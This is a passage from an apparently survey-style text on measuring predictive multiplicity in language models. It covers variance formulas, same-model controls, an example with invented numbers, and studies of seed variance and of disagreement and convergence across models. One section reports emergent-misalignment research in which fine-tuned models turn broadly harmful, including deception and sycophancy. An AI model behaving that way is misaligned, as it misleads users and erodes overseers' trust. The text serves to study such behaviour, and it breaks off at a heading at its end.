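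Two recent proposals cover what else to disclose. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) contains 45 questions for anyone who uses a judge model. They cover validity tests and reliability tests separately, and also cover whether the test set included hard cases, whether the criteria changed during tuning and whether the report breaks down its averages. A study of multiplicity could break down the judge's error rates by topic and by run. Yang and colleagues focus on the technical record, asking for the effect of swapping the order of the answers, the correlation between repeated votes, the share of judge replies that the software could read and the rule for handling the rest.

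Their own experiment shows why the last item matters. When two judges debated a verdict, the software recorded an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A. Nobody had logged how often this happened, so Yang and colleagues could not say how much of the change in verdicts came from the debate. In a study of multiplicity, a similar rule could create conflicts on its own. If 2% of replies are unreadable and the software counts them as "different", ten models whose answers all mean the same thing would show an ambiguity of 17% against the reference model, even if every readable verdict were correct.

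## Sample sizes, control comparisons and a worked measurement

Measuring multiplicity in free text requires sampling training runs, prompts, and several answers from each run to each prompt. A large sample of one does not make up for a small sample of another.

### What each sample size controls

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how often the runs of one recipe tell tenants to go to court. With $K$ runs, $n$ prompts and $m$ answers per run and prompt, the variance of the estimate is roughly

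$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{prompt}}}{Kn} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{Knm}$$

The first term comes from differences between runs in how often they recommend court overall, and the second from differences between prompts in how often they lead to that advice. The third comes from runs responding differently to particular prompts, and the last from random sampling of answers. If the runs' overall rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points, the standard error with eight runs is at least 1.4 points, however many prompts and answers the analyst adds.

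Sampling more answers per prompt helps most with rare behavior. If a run gives a dangerous answer 3% of the time, a sample of 20 answers has only a 46% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 99 answers.

The number of answers also limits which conflict thresholds make sense. Suppose two identical runs split their answers 50/50 between two meaning classes. With 20 answers from each, their measured total variation reaches 0.3 by chance in 8% of comparisons. If a reference run is compared with seven identical rivals, at least one of them reaches 0.3 on 34% of such prompts, and at least one reaches 0.5 on 1.4%.

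### Why a few runs give a lower bound

Ambiguity and discrepancy are maxima over runs, so leaving out runs can only lower them. Let $T$ be the runs that the analyst has trained, a subset of the full Rashomon set $S_\epsilon$. For every prompt $i$,

$$\max_{h \in T} c_i(h) \le \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} c_i(h)$$

Averaging over the prompts gives the result for ambiguity. The result for discrepancy follows in the same way, because its maximum is also taken over fewer runs. The inequality holds only when the prompts and the reference run are the same and the comparisons contain no errors. If the judge makes errors or there are too few answers per prompt, measured ambiguity may no longer be a lower bound.

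Measured ambiguity can keep rising over many additional runs. A behavior present in a share $p$ of runs appears at least once among $K$ runs with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. If the share is 10%, the probability is 41% with 5 runs, 65% with 10 and 96% with 30. If none of eight runs shows a behavior, it could be present in up to 31% of the recipe's runs (a 95% upper limit).

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) compares a sample of models with a complete Rashomon set. An algorithm that lists every sparse decision tree within the tolerance found over two million trees on COMPAS, with an ambiguity of 0.52. Ordinary training with varied data and settings reached 0.48 with only 500 trees. This is encouraging, but small decision trees may be easier to sample well than language models.

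The variety of the models mattered more than their number. In an artificial problem where half the test points were disputed by design, 200 trees trained on resampled data revealed more of the disagreement than 10,000 trees trained on a single fixed dataset. An analyst studying only the effect of random seeds should still hold the training data fixed.

Ambiguity depends on the number of runs, so a report should also give an average measure, such as pairwise disagreement. The expected pairwise disagreement among randomly drawn runs is the same with five runs as with fifty, though more runs make the estimate more precise. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* states that any estimate from a partial set understates the true multiplicity, which is correct for maxima but not for this average.

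Frohnapfel and colleagues propose another companion measure. Their conflict ratio for an input is the share of models that give the less common of two labels:

$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_0, n_1)}{n_0 + n_1}$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ count the models that predict each label. The δ-ambiguity is the share of inputs with a conflict ratio above $\delta$, and setting $\delta$ to 0 gives ordinary ambiguity. With a higher $\delta$, a single model that differs from the rest of a large set no longer counts as a conflict. The conflict ratio extends directly to free text as the share of runs whose most likely class differs from the most common class across runs.

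### Intervals that include variation between runs

Eight training runs provide only eight independent outcomes of training, even if they produce thousands of answers, so an interval that treats every answer as independent will be too narrow. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released 25 retrained copies of the language model BERT, introduced the Multi-Bootstrap method to deal with this. It repeatedly draws runs and test items with replacement, keeping each run's predictions together, and recomputes the result each time. The spread of those results is used as the uncertainty.

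In one example, the paper compared two ways of reducing a measure of gender bias. Resampling both runs and items gave a p-value of 0.132, which is weak evidence of a difference. Resampling only the runs gave 0.005, and resampling only the items gave 0.053. Ignoring either source of variation would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

When the analyst draws eight runs with replacement, some runs usually appear more than once. A run never differs from its own copy, and such pairs make up an eighth of the total on average, so the analyst should leave them out of pairwise measures. Resampling runs does not suit ambiguity, because a resample of eight contains only about five different runs and therefore tends to give a lower maximum. For ambiguity, the analyst can resample prompts alone and state that the interval applies only to these eight runs.

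Variation between training runs can be larger than the error that researchers usually report. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Mean scores on a set of 1,000 questions were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. They estimate the sampling error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and call the variation from training roughly twice as large. Decoding was deterministic, so none of the variation came from sampling answers.

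The factor of two is rough. It seems to compare a range with a margin of error, and three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The 95% interval for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Still, the result undermined five conclusions they had already written down, because the differences behind those conclusions were smaller than the gap between seeds. They calculate that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

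The low-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. A tolerance of two points would exclude that run from the Rashomon set, so the experiment is better evidence of uneven training than of multiplicity. However, all three runs reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning lengths were similar, between 132 and 152 words.

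### Control comparisons

The most useful control compares a model with itself. The analyst draws two separate batches of answers from one run, labels them as different runs, and sends them through the same judge and formulas as the real comparison. Any excess disagreement between the batches comes from chance or from a fault in the pipeline.

The number of batches the control needs depends on the measure. Two are enough for excess disagreement, but ambiguity over eight runs takes the largest of seven differences from the reference, so its control needs eight batches from one run. With only two batches, there would be one comparison in which noise could cross the threshold instead of seven, and the control would understate the ambiguity that noise alone produces.

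A second control shuffles the run names and requires no new answers. For each prompt, a program pools the labelled answers from all runs, splits them at random into groups of the original size, and recomputes the measure. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what values to expect if the labelled answers didn't depend on the run. But shuffling happens after the judge has assigned its labels, so it cannot detect a judge that treats one run's writing style differently. The same-model control cannot detect this either, because all its batches share one style. To detect it, people need to check the judge's errors for each run.

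Statisticians call this kind of comparison a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied one to text in order to check whether a company's API (the interface through which customers send prompts) really serves the model it advertises. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, here defined as a squared distance:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z, z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y, z)$$

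The answers $y$ and $y'$ come from model $P$, the answers $z$ and $z'$ come from model $Q$, and $k$ measures the similarity of two answers. Gao and colleagues defined $k$ as the number of positions at which the two answers have the same token. The statistic is large when answers from the same model resemble each other more than answers from different models do. One can compute the p-value by shuffling answers between the two samples.

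With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a real change about three times in four. The changes included compressing the model's weights and adding a hidden watermark to its text. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

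In summer 2024, a test applied to commercial services flagged 11 of 31 versions of Meta's Llama models as different from the published weights. The model behind such a service may change, so anyone who collects answers through one should repeat the same-model control on different days. A different test, which *DiFR* (2025) attributes to Zhu and colleagues, needs only one answer per prompt from the service but also requires access to a reference model's token probabilities.

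The meaning of a significant result depends on $k$. If $k$ compares tokens, the result can be significant just because two runs phrase the same advice differently. If $k$ is 1 for answers in the same meaning class and 0 otherwise, the statistic is exactly twice the excess disagreement. Even then, a small p-value shows only that the distributions differ. The size of the difference matters more, because a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial one.

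### Baselines and the choice of prompts

The same-model control provides a baseline for one question: how much does switching runs add to resampling? A claim that runs agree more than independent models would needs another baseline. The monoculture estimates from Jo, which depended on that choice, came partly from the recorded answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A baseline that allowed only for each model's accuracy made the models look strongly correlated. The alternative was a formula from educational testing,

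$$\Pr(\text{model } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how strongly ability matters for it, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. Once the baseline allowed for easy and hard items, much of the correlation vanished, and some of it became slightly negative.

The results also depended on which models were included. OpenAI's models appeared nearly independent when analyzed alone, and their correlation emerged as models from other developers were added. The formula estimates an item's difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so it counts an item as hard if all the models fail on it together. This problem would be extreme in a pool of eight runs from one recipe. Jo also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Jo advises choosing baselines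 by reasoning about what agreement should count as expected, reporting results under several, and investigating when they conflict. Jo leaves open what baseline would suit free text.

Even a measure that needs no such baseline depends on the prompts. Choosing prompts because they make runs disagree, then reporting the disagreement on only those prompts, inflates the score. Suppose the runs truly conflict on 50 of 1,000 prompts, and a screening step keeps 200 prompts that include all 50. Ambiguity is then 25% on the selected prompts, compared with 5% on all 1,000.

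Selection also picks up chance differences. If two identical runs each give one of two answers to every prompt with equal probability, and the analyst draws one answer from each run and keeps only the prompts where they differ, disagreement on those prompts is 100%. New answers to the same prompts would differ only half the time. Drawing new answers after selection corrects this. To describe ordinary use, the analyst should measure a random sample of real prompts, or weight each selected prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection.

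The wording of the prompts matters as well as their subject. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent language models requests for advice that signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, Black users appeared to receive more favourable answers with some signals and less favourable answers with others. Prompts written in only one style may likewise give a misleading estimate of how often runs conflict.

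### A complete measurement with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A legal charity fine-tunes a model ten times on tenants' questions, changing only the seed. Eight runs pass its compliance test on 500 selection prompts, and the charity names the first passing run the reference. It then draws 200 other prompts at random from last year's questions and samples 20 answers to each prompt from each of the eight runs, for a total of 8 × 200 × 20 = 32,000 answers.

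Each prompt has 160 answers, which form 12,720 pairs. Judging every pair for every prompt would take 2,544,000 verdicts, or twice as many if each pair is judged in both orders. The charity instead defines five categories for the main step an answer recommends: contact the landlord, take formal action, do nothing, another step, or no clear recommendation. Labelling each answer once takes 32,000 verdicts. Because each run has only 20 answers, the charity chooses a total variation of 0.5 as its main threshold before looking at the results.

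The prompts fall into four groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the average disagreement in each group equals its expected value.

| Prompts | What the eight runs recommend | Disagreement between runs | Disagreement within runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | All runs always recommend the same step | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Every run splits 70/30 between the same two steps | 0.42 | 0.42 |
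| 20 | One run always recommends a different step from the other seven | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | Four runs split 90/10 and the other four 10/90 | 0.546 | 0.18 |

Twenty prompts have one dissenting run, which varies from prompt to prompt. That run is in 7 of the 28 pairs of runs, so the disagreement rate between runs on these prompts is 0.25. Averaged over all 200 prompts, disagreement between runs is (50 × 0.42 + 20 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.546)/200, or 15.7%. Disagreement within runs is (50 × 0.42 + 10 × 0.18)/200, or 11.4%. Excess disagreement is the difference, 4.3 percentage points.

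At the main threshold, at least one run conflicts with the reference on each of the last 30 prompts, so ambiguity is 15%. The run that differs most from the reference conflicts with it on 15 prompts, so discrepancy is 7.5%.

For the same-model control, the charity draws seven more batches of 20 answers per prompt from the reference run and treats the eight batches as eight runs. This means generating and labelling 28,000 more answers, but it requires no more training. The intervals for the three disagreement rates come from resampling both runs and prompts, or batches and prompts for the control. The intervals for ambiguity and discrepancy reflect only the choice of prompts.

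| Measure | Eight runs | 95% interval | Same-model control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between runs | 15.7% | 12.8% to 18.6% | 11.4% | 8.9% to 13.9% |
| Disagreement within runs | 11.4% | 8.9% to 13.9% | 11.4% | 8.9% to 13.9% |
| Excess disagreement | 4.3% | 2.7% to 6.0% | 0.0% | −0.1% to 0.1% |
| Ambiguity, threshold 0.5 | 15.0% | 10% to 20% | 0% | 0% to 2% |
| Ambiguity, threshold 0.3 | 21.5% | 16% to 27% | 6.5% | 3% to 10% |
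| Discrepancy, threshold 0.5 | 7.5% | 4% to 11% | 0% | 0% to 2% |

Most of the 15.7% is variation that tenants would face from any single run. The interval for the excess of between-run over within-run disagreement, which compares the two rates prompt by prompt, is well above zero. The separate intervals for the two rates overlap, but they don't account for the fact that both rates rise and fall with the same prompts. In 1,000 shuffles of the run names, the excess is never above 0.2%.

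The control also shows why the lower threshold is a poor choice here. At 0.3, about 13 of the 50 prompts on which every run splits 70/30 count as conflicts by chance. Subtracting the control's 6.5% happens to give the right answer because they fall on prompts with no real conflicts. If some fell on prompts that also had real conflicts, subtraction would remove too much.

The charity then recomputes ambiguity for every possible subset of its runs, taking one member as the reference:

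| Runs in the subset | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ambiguity, threshold 0.5 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

The 15% share is still rising at eight runs, so it is best read as a lower bound for the recipe. Average excess disagreement is 4.3% at every subset size. In two thirds of the conflicts, only one run disagrees with the rest. If the charity counts only prompts on which more than a fifth of the runs disagree with the rest, the share falls to 5%.

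### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret or repeat such a measurement:

- the base model, the fine-tuning recipe, and what differed between runs
- how many runs the analyst trained, how many passed, and by what criterion, tolerance and reference run
- where the measurement prompts came from, how the analyst chose them, and whether they were separate from the selection prompts
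- the number of answers per prompt, the decoding settings and, for a hosted model, the dates of collection
- the sameness test with its full category definitions, and results under a second grouping
- the judge model, its instruction, its error rates against human labels, its unreadable replies, and the results from at least one other judge
- disagreement between runs, disagreement within runs, and the excess
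- ambiguity and discrepancy with their thresholds, the number of runs behind them, and how ambiguity grew as runs were added
- the same-model control for every measure
- what the analyst resampled to obtain each interval
- the baseline behind any claim that agreement or disagreement is unusually high
- which of these choices the analyst fixed before seeing the results

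## What has been measured in free text across models

A full measurement of predictive multiplicity in free text would compare training runs of the same recipe, keep only runs of equal quality, sample each run several times on every prompt, and count conflicts in meaning for each prompt. No published study appears to do all four, though someone may have reported such results under another name, such as seed variance. Recent papers on ambiguity and Rashomon sets mostly deal with classifiers. In one, Apicella and colleagues found that ambiguity levelled off at moderate tolerances, so admitting more networks added few new conflicts. Another, *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, defines its Rashomon set by the error rate on labelled data, which free text usually lacks. Long's decoding Rashomon set covers free text, but it concerns harm rather than conflicting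 answers.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a model's harmfulness score changes when someone repeats a fine-tuning run with a different seed. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose datasets with no safety-related questions, using five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They then sent every fine-tuned model 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse. The harmfulness score is the share of requests for which a judge model decided that the answer gave substantial help.

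Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, but the amount depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, after four passes through one dataset, the Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fraser and colleagues measured these scores at a temperature of 0.7, where sampling also affects the score. With one answer to each of 440 prompts, sampling adds a standard deviation of at most about two percentage points to a score in this range, so it probably explains only part of the gap. They also tested at a temperature of zero, where any difference between the runs comes from training.

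Fraser and colleagues also ran the test five times on the same model, which is a form of same-model control, and found that the score varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. But they compared only overall scores, not the runs' answers to each prompt. Scores of 0.73 and 0.82 mean that the judge gave the two runs different labels on at least 9% and at most 45% of the requests. They could calculate the exact figure from the labels they collected for each request. They also did not screen the runs for equal quality, and a company with a limit on harmfulness might well accept the first run and reject the second.

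*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice, using three seeds per recipe. Its bias score compares a model's average answer to neutral prompts with its average answer to prompts that contain a nudge. In a test of anchoring, for example, the neutral prompt asks which allocation level the model would choose, and the prompt with the nudge first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%.

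They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and computed the standard deviation of each bias score across the seeds. Bias scores varied somewhat with the seed, slightly more than scores for abilities such as factual knowledge. They then trained each model on the other's fine-tuning data. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. This suggests that runs of one recipe will usually share broad tendencies, since they start from the same pretrained weights.

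Runs that respond equally to a nudge can still give different answers. For example, one run might allocate 50% without the nudge and 70% with it, while another allocates 20% and 40%. The nudge raises both allocations by 20 percentage points, but someone asking for an allocation would get very different advice from the two runs.

### How equal averages can hide different answers

As with classifiers, overall rates can also hide disagreement on individual requests. Two runs that each refuse 88 of 440 harmful requests both have a harmfulness score of 0.80, whether they refuse the same 88 or entirely different ones.

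Answers with the same label can also differ. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, the judge counted answers from a Llama and a Mistral model as helping with the same hateful request, though one answer was essentially harmless and the other was highly toxic.

Research on emergent misalignment provides a larger test of what an average leaves out. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers usually ask a few open questions, often eight, and measure the share of free-text answers that a judge model rates as coherent but misaligned.

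In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared this single rate with separate scores for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models, and used 3,202 prompts for the separate scores. They sampled ten answers to each free-form prompt, and two judge models scored all the answers. Each score is the change from the original model divided by the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate.

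Among 1,317 pairs of models with the same overall misalignment rate, the two models typically differed by 0.28 on the behavior that separated them most. When one model was measured on different random samples of the prompts, the comparable difference was 0.07. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20, and in most of these pairs the largest difference was in deception.

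Domingues and colleagues' scaling enlarges these differences for deception, because the original models had deception rates of 46% to 70%, which left limited room for an increase. For two models with the same starting point, a scaled gap of 0.28 is a raw difference of only 8 to 15 percentage points. Even so, the result shows that models with matching averages can behave differently. The comparison does not show how much the seed matters, because the paired models differed in base model, training data or both, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. They acknowledge that their confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs.

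Other papers on emergent misalignment add little about that variation:

- *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds but reports the mean of the three, which removes the variation a study of multiplicity needs.
- *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, draws 150 answers to each of eight questions from every fine-tuned model. That is enough to estimate how each model divides its answers among meaning classes, but the paper pools them into one misalignment rate.
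- *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes closest to searching a Rashomon set. It varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for runs that fitted the training data equally well but were better aligned on other questions. It found no strong examples.

The failed search in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* is some evidence that runs with equal training loss have similar average alignment, though they could still give conflicting answers to particular questions.

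### Conflicts between models from different developers

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, compared free-text answers scenario by scenario on a very large scale. They had language models write requests that force a choice between two good principles. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Following that instruction conflicts with giving good business advice. To make the choices harder, they also generated versions in which the user clearly leans towards one side.

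They sent the scenarios to 12 models, five each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). An automated step then matched every answer to a point on this scale. If $r_j^v$ is model $j$'s score for value $v$, the disagreement on scenario $x$ is

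$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v\big)$$

where SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high if $D$ was at least 1.5. For two models, the standard deviation is half the difference between their scores, so they must be at least three points apart. For 12 models the same threshold is harder to reach. If eleven models score 6 and one scores 3, the standard deviation is only 0.83, although the odd one out is three points from all the others.

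Of 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 (about 73%) showed significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 (about 23%) showed substantial disagreement across most of the models. The 73% figure is probably the closest published equivalent of ambiguity for free text, if ambiguity is defined as the share of cases where any two models conflict.

Several features of the study raise that figure. Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to make models disagree, so the rate for ordinary requests should be much lower. They also removed near-duplicates with a method that favours scenarios with more disagreement, and if they selected the 300,000 this way, the share is too high even for the requests they generated. Their formula uses one score per model for each value, so a difference that would disappear if someone asked again counts as much as a lasting one. The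 12 models also don't form a Rashomon set, since nobody screened them for equal quality.

Models from the same developer also disagreed often. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues counted 26,295 scenarios with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models alone, and 9,245 between two Anthropic models, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet. They attribute the systematic differences between the Anthropic models mainly to a safety filter, focused particularly on biological risks, that Anthropic had added to Opus. The filter was a deliberate choice about one product, and a comparison between seeds would hold it fixed.

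### The link to flaws in a written specification

Zhang and colleagues used disagreement to find weak points in the rules that developers write for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. If the rules are clear, at least one of several very different answers should comply, so when all of them break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues had three judge models check the five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec and took the majority verdict. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or could not tell. All five models failed on 1.1% of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios and on 5.1% of 1,000 scenarios with high disagreement between the OpenAI models. When the researchers grouped scenarios by level of disagreement, the rate at which all five failed rose from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest.

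So failure by every model is more likely when the models disagree more, although it was uncommon even in the group with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to flaws in the rules based on their reading of individual cases. In one, the rule to assume that users have good intentions conflicted with a safety restriction, so both helping and refusing broke a rule. The numbers alone are also consistent with another explanation, that sensitive requests both divide models and make judges more likely to find fault.

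The judges often disagreed as well. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of 5,000 answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36% and 37%. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues examined the conflicting verdicts and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules, not from oversights. For example, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the list of topics because it contained nothing false, while another flagged it because leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate.

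### Similar answers from different developers

Other studies emphasise similarities between the answers of models from different developers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as a request for a motto or a product description. It drew 50 answers from each model to each request at temperature 1 and compared them by embedding similarity.

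In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers matched word for word, such as the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself," which two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both produced.

Jiang and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly, so their figures can be used to roughly estimate excess disagreement, with embedding similarity replacing a same-or-different verdict. Their published distribution implies that answers from the same model have an average similarity of about 0.86. Similarity between answers from different models is 0.04 to 0.15 lower, so switching models changed the answers somewhat more than asking the same model again.

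Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this only as a reference for the scale, because answers to the same request share a topic and format anyway. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models using a stricter comparison, pairs of answers that give different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

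Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program identified the ideas. The least similar models in Jiang and colleagues' study averaged 0.71, about the same as answers with different ideas. Some convergence remains after accounting for this baseline. Even under settings meant to increase variety, 61% of the same-model pairs in that study exceeded 0.8, about two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas.

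Schaeffer and colleagues also used a test that comes closer to meaning classes. A language model read 2,150 of the original answers to a request for a metaphor involving time and recorded what each one compared time to. 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving, although Jiang and colleagues had described a smaller second group built around weaving, based on embeddings. The labels therefore support strong convergence on this request, but not the division into two groups. Neither study has a human baseline, and people may well choose rivers often too.

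*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for one-word answers and checks whether they match exactly, so it needs no embeddings or judges. The current version covers 105 models, up from 44 in the first two versions. Parikh gave each model 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers. In 28 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of the answers, and in the median category the most common word accounted for 58%. When asked to pick any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

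The pattern mostly held when Parikh removed the one-word limit and looked at the first answer each model committed to. Oak was still that answer in 95% of replies about trees. Categories made up of names were an exception. The most common painter was Picasso when models were limited to one word and Vincent van Gogh when they could write freely. For 20 categories, Parikh also compared the models with US students who had listed examples in earlier studies. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of the students' first answers.

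Parikh's repeated samples show whether a model departs from the common answer consistently or only in some runs. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, so replacing it with a model that always says "cheddar" would change the cheese answer every time. WizardLM-2, an older open model, gave many unusual answers at the normal temperature but mostly ordinary ones at a temperature of zero, so much of its apparent disagreement with other models was variation between its own answers.

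*Artificial Hivemind* and the census both lack the first two parts of a full measurement because they compare models from many developers without screening them for quality. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) is limited in a different way because it measures variation in scores of creative output, such as originality, and two equally original stories can have nothing in common. It attributes 41% to 51% of that variation to the choice of model and 11% to 34% to repeated sampling from one model, a split that resembles the one between excess disagreement and within-model variation.

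### Why some studies find conflict and others convergence

Zhang and colleagues found that models disagreed in most scenarios, while Jiang and colleagues and Parikh found that models converge. These results are compatible because the studies used different prompts, tests of sameness and summary statistics.

| Study | Prompts | Two answers are alike if | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Choices between two values | they favour each value to a similar degree | Share of scenarios on which any two of 12 models conflict |
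| Jiang and colleagues | Open-ended requests from real users | their embeddings are close | Average similarity of pairs of answers |
| Parikh | Requests to name something | they are the same word | Share of answers that give the most common word |

When asked to name a tree, models can all give the most typical example, because there are hundreds of acceptable answers and no developer has a reason to train its model to prefer one. A conflict between two values has few sensible responses, and developers have strong and differing views on which is right.

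Small changes to the prompt also affect the result, as does letting the model avoid choosing. Schaeffer and colleagues tested requests for metaphors on 12 topics. When the prompt asked for unexpected imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing values, and the models did so 48% to 100% of the time.

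The tests of sameness can also give opposite results for the same answers. Suppose one model writes that moving to the cloud "will cut our IT costs by 50%" and another writes that it "could cut our IT costs by up to 50%". The embeddings would be very close, but Zhang and colleagues' scale would probably place the answers well apart, because the first gives the guarantee the user asked for and the second withholds it. The reverse would happen with metaphors about time. A river and a thief are different ideas, but a scale for following instructions would give both answers the same score because both do what the user asked.

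The studies also summarize disagreement differently. Zhang and colleagues' 73% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 66 possible pairs of models conflicts. If a single model dissented in each of those scenarios, 11 of the 66 pairs would conflict, and average pairwise disagreement across all scenarios would be about 12%. Parikh's figures can instead make disagreement look smaller than it is. The 105 models choose "serendipity" 46% of the time, a high rate given that they could pick any English word. But the remaining answers are spread over 121 other words, so two answers drawn at random from the pool would still differ about 78% of the time.

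## When disagreement is arbitrary and when it is acceptable variety

A high disagreement score can reflect acceptable variety as well as arbitrary answers. Two training runs that write different poems about autumn can both satisfy the request. But if two runs give a parent different maximum doses of the same medicine for the same child, at least one answer is wrong, and a random seed determined which one the parent received. The measures count both cases as conflicts, so interpreting a score requires judging when it matters that someone could have received a different answer.

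### Arbitrary treatment of one person

The usual objection to predictive multiplicity is that a person's outcome depends on something unrelated to them. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) make this case for medicine in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. For each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and network design, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The share of images on which the copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one blood-cell classifier to 50% for one breast-ultrasound classifier.

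The 50% figure probably overstates multiplicity. Lockfisch and colleagues treated models as equally good if their accuracies did not differ significantly in a statistical test, but for one breast-ultrasound design the accuracies differed by up to 16 percentage points. When a test does not detect a gap that large, its result is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

They recommend running several models and referring a case to a doctor when the models disagree. A pharmacy could do the same with written advice. Comparing models would not catch every error, because all 50 copies gave some images the same wrong diagnosis.

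The people affected also seem to object to arbitrary outcomes. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed lay people, who thought that multiplicity made outcomes, but not the procedure, less fair. They opposed both simply using one good model and choosing at random. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that the ethical literature contains little evidence on how often a model's arbitrary output becomes an arbitrary decision when a person has the final say.

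### Why the same rule everywhere can be worse

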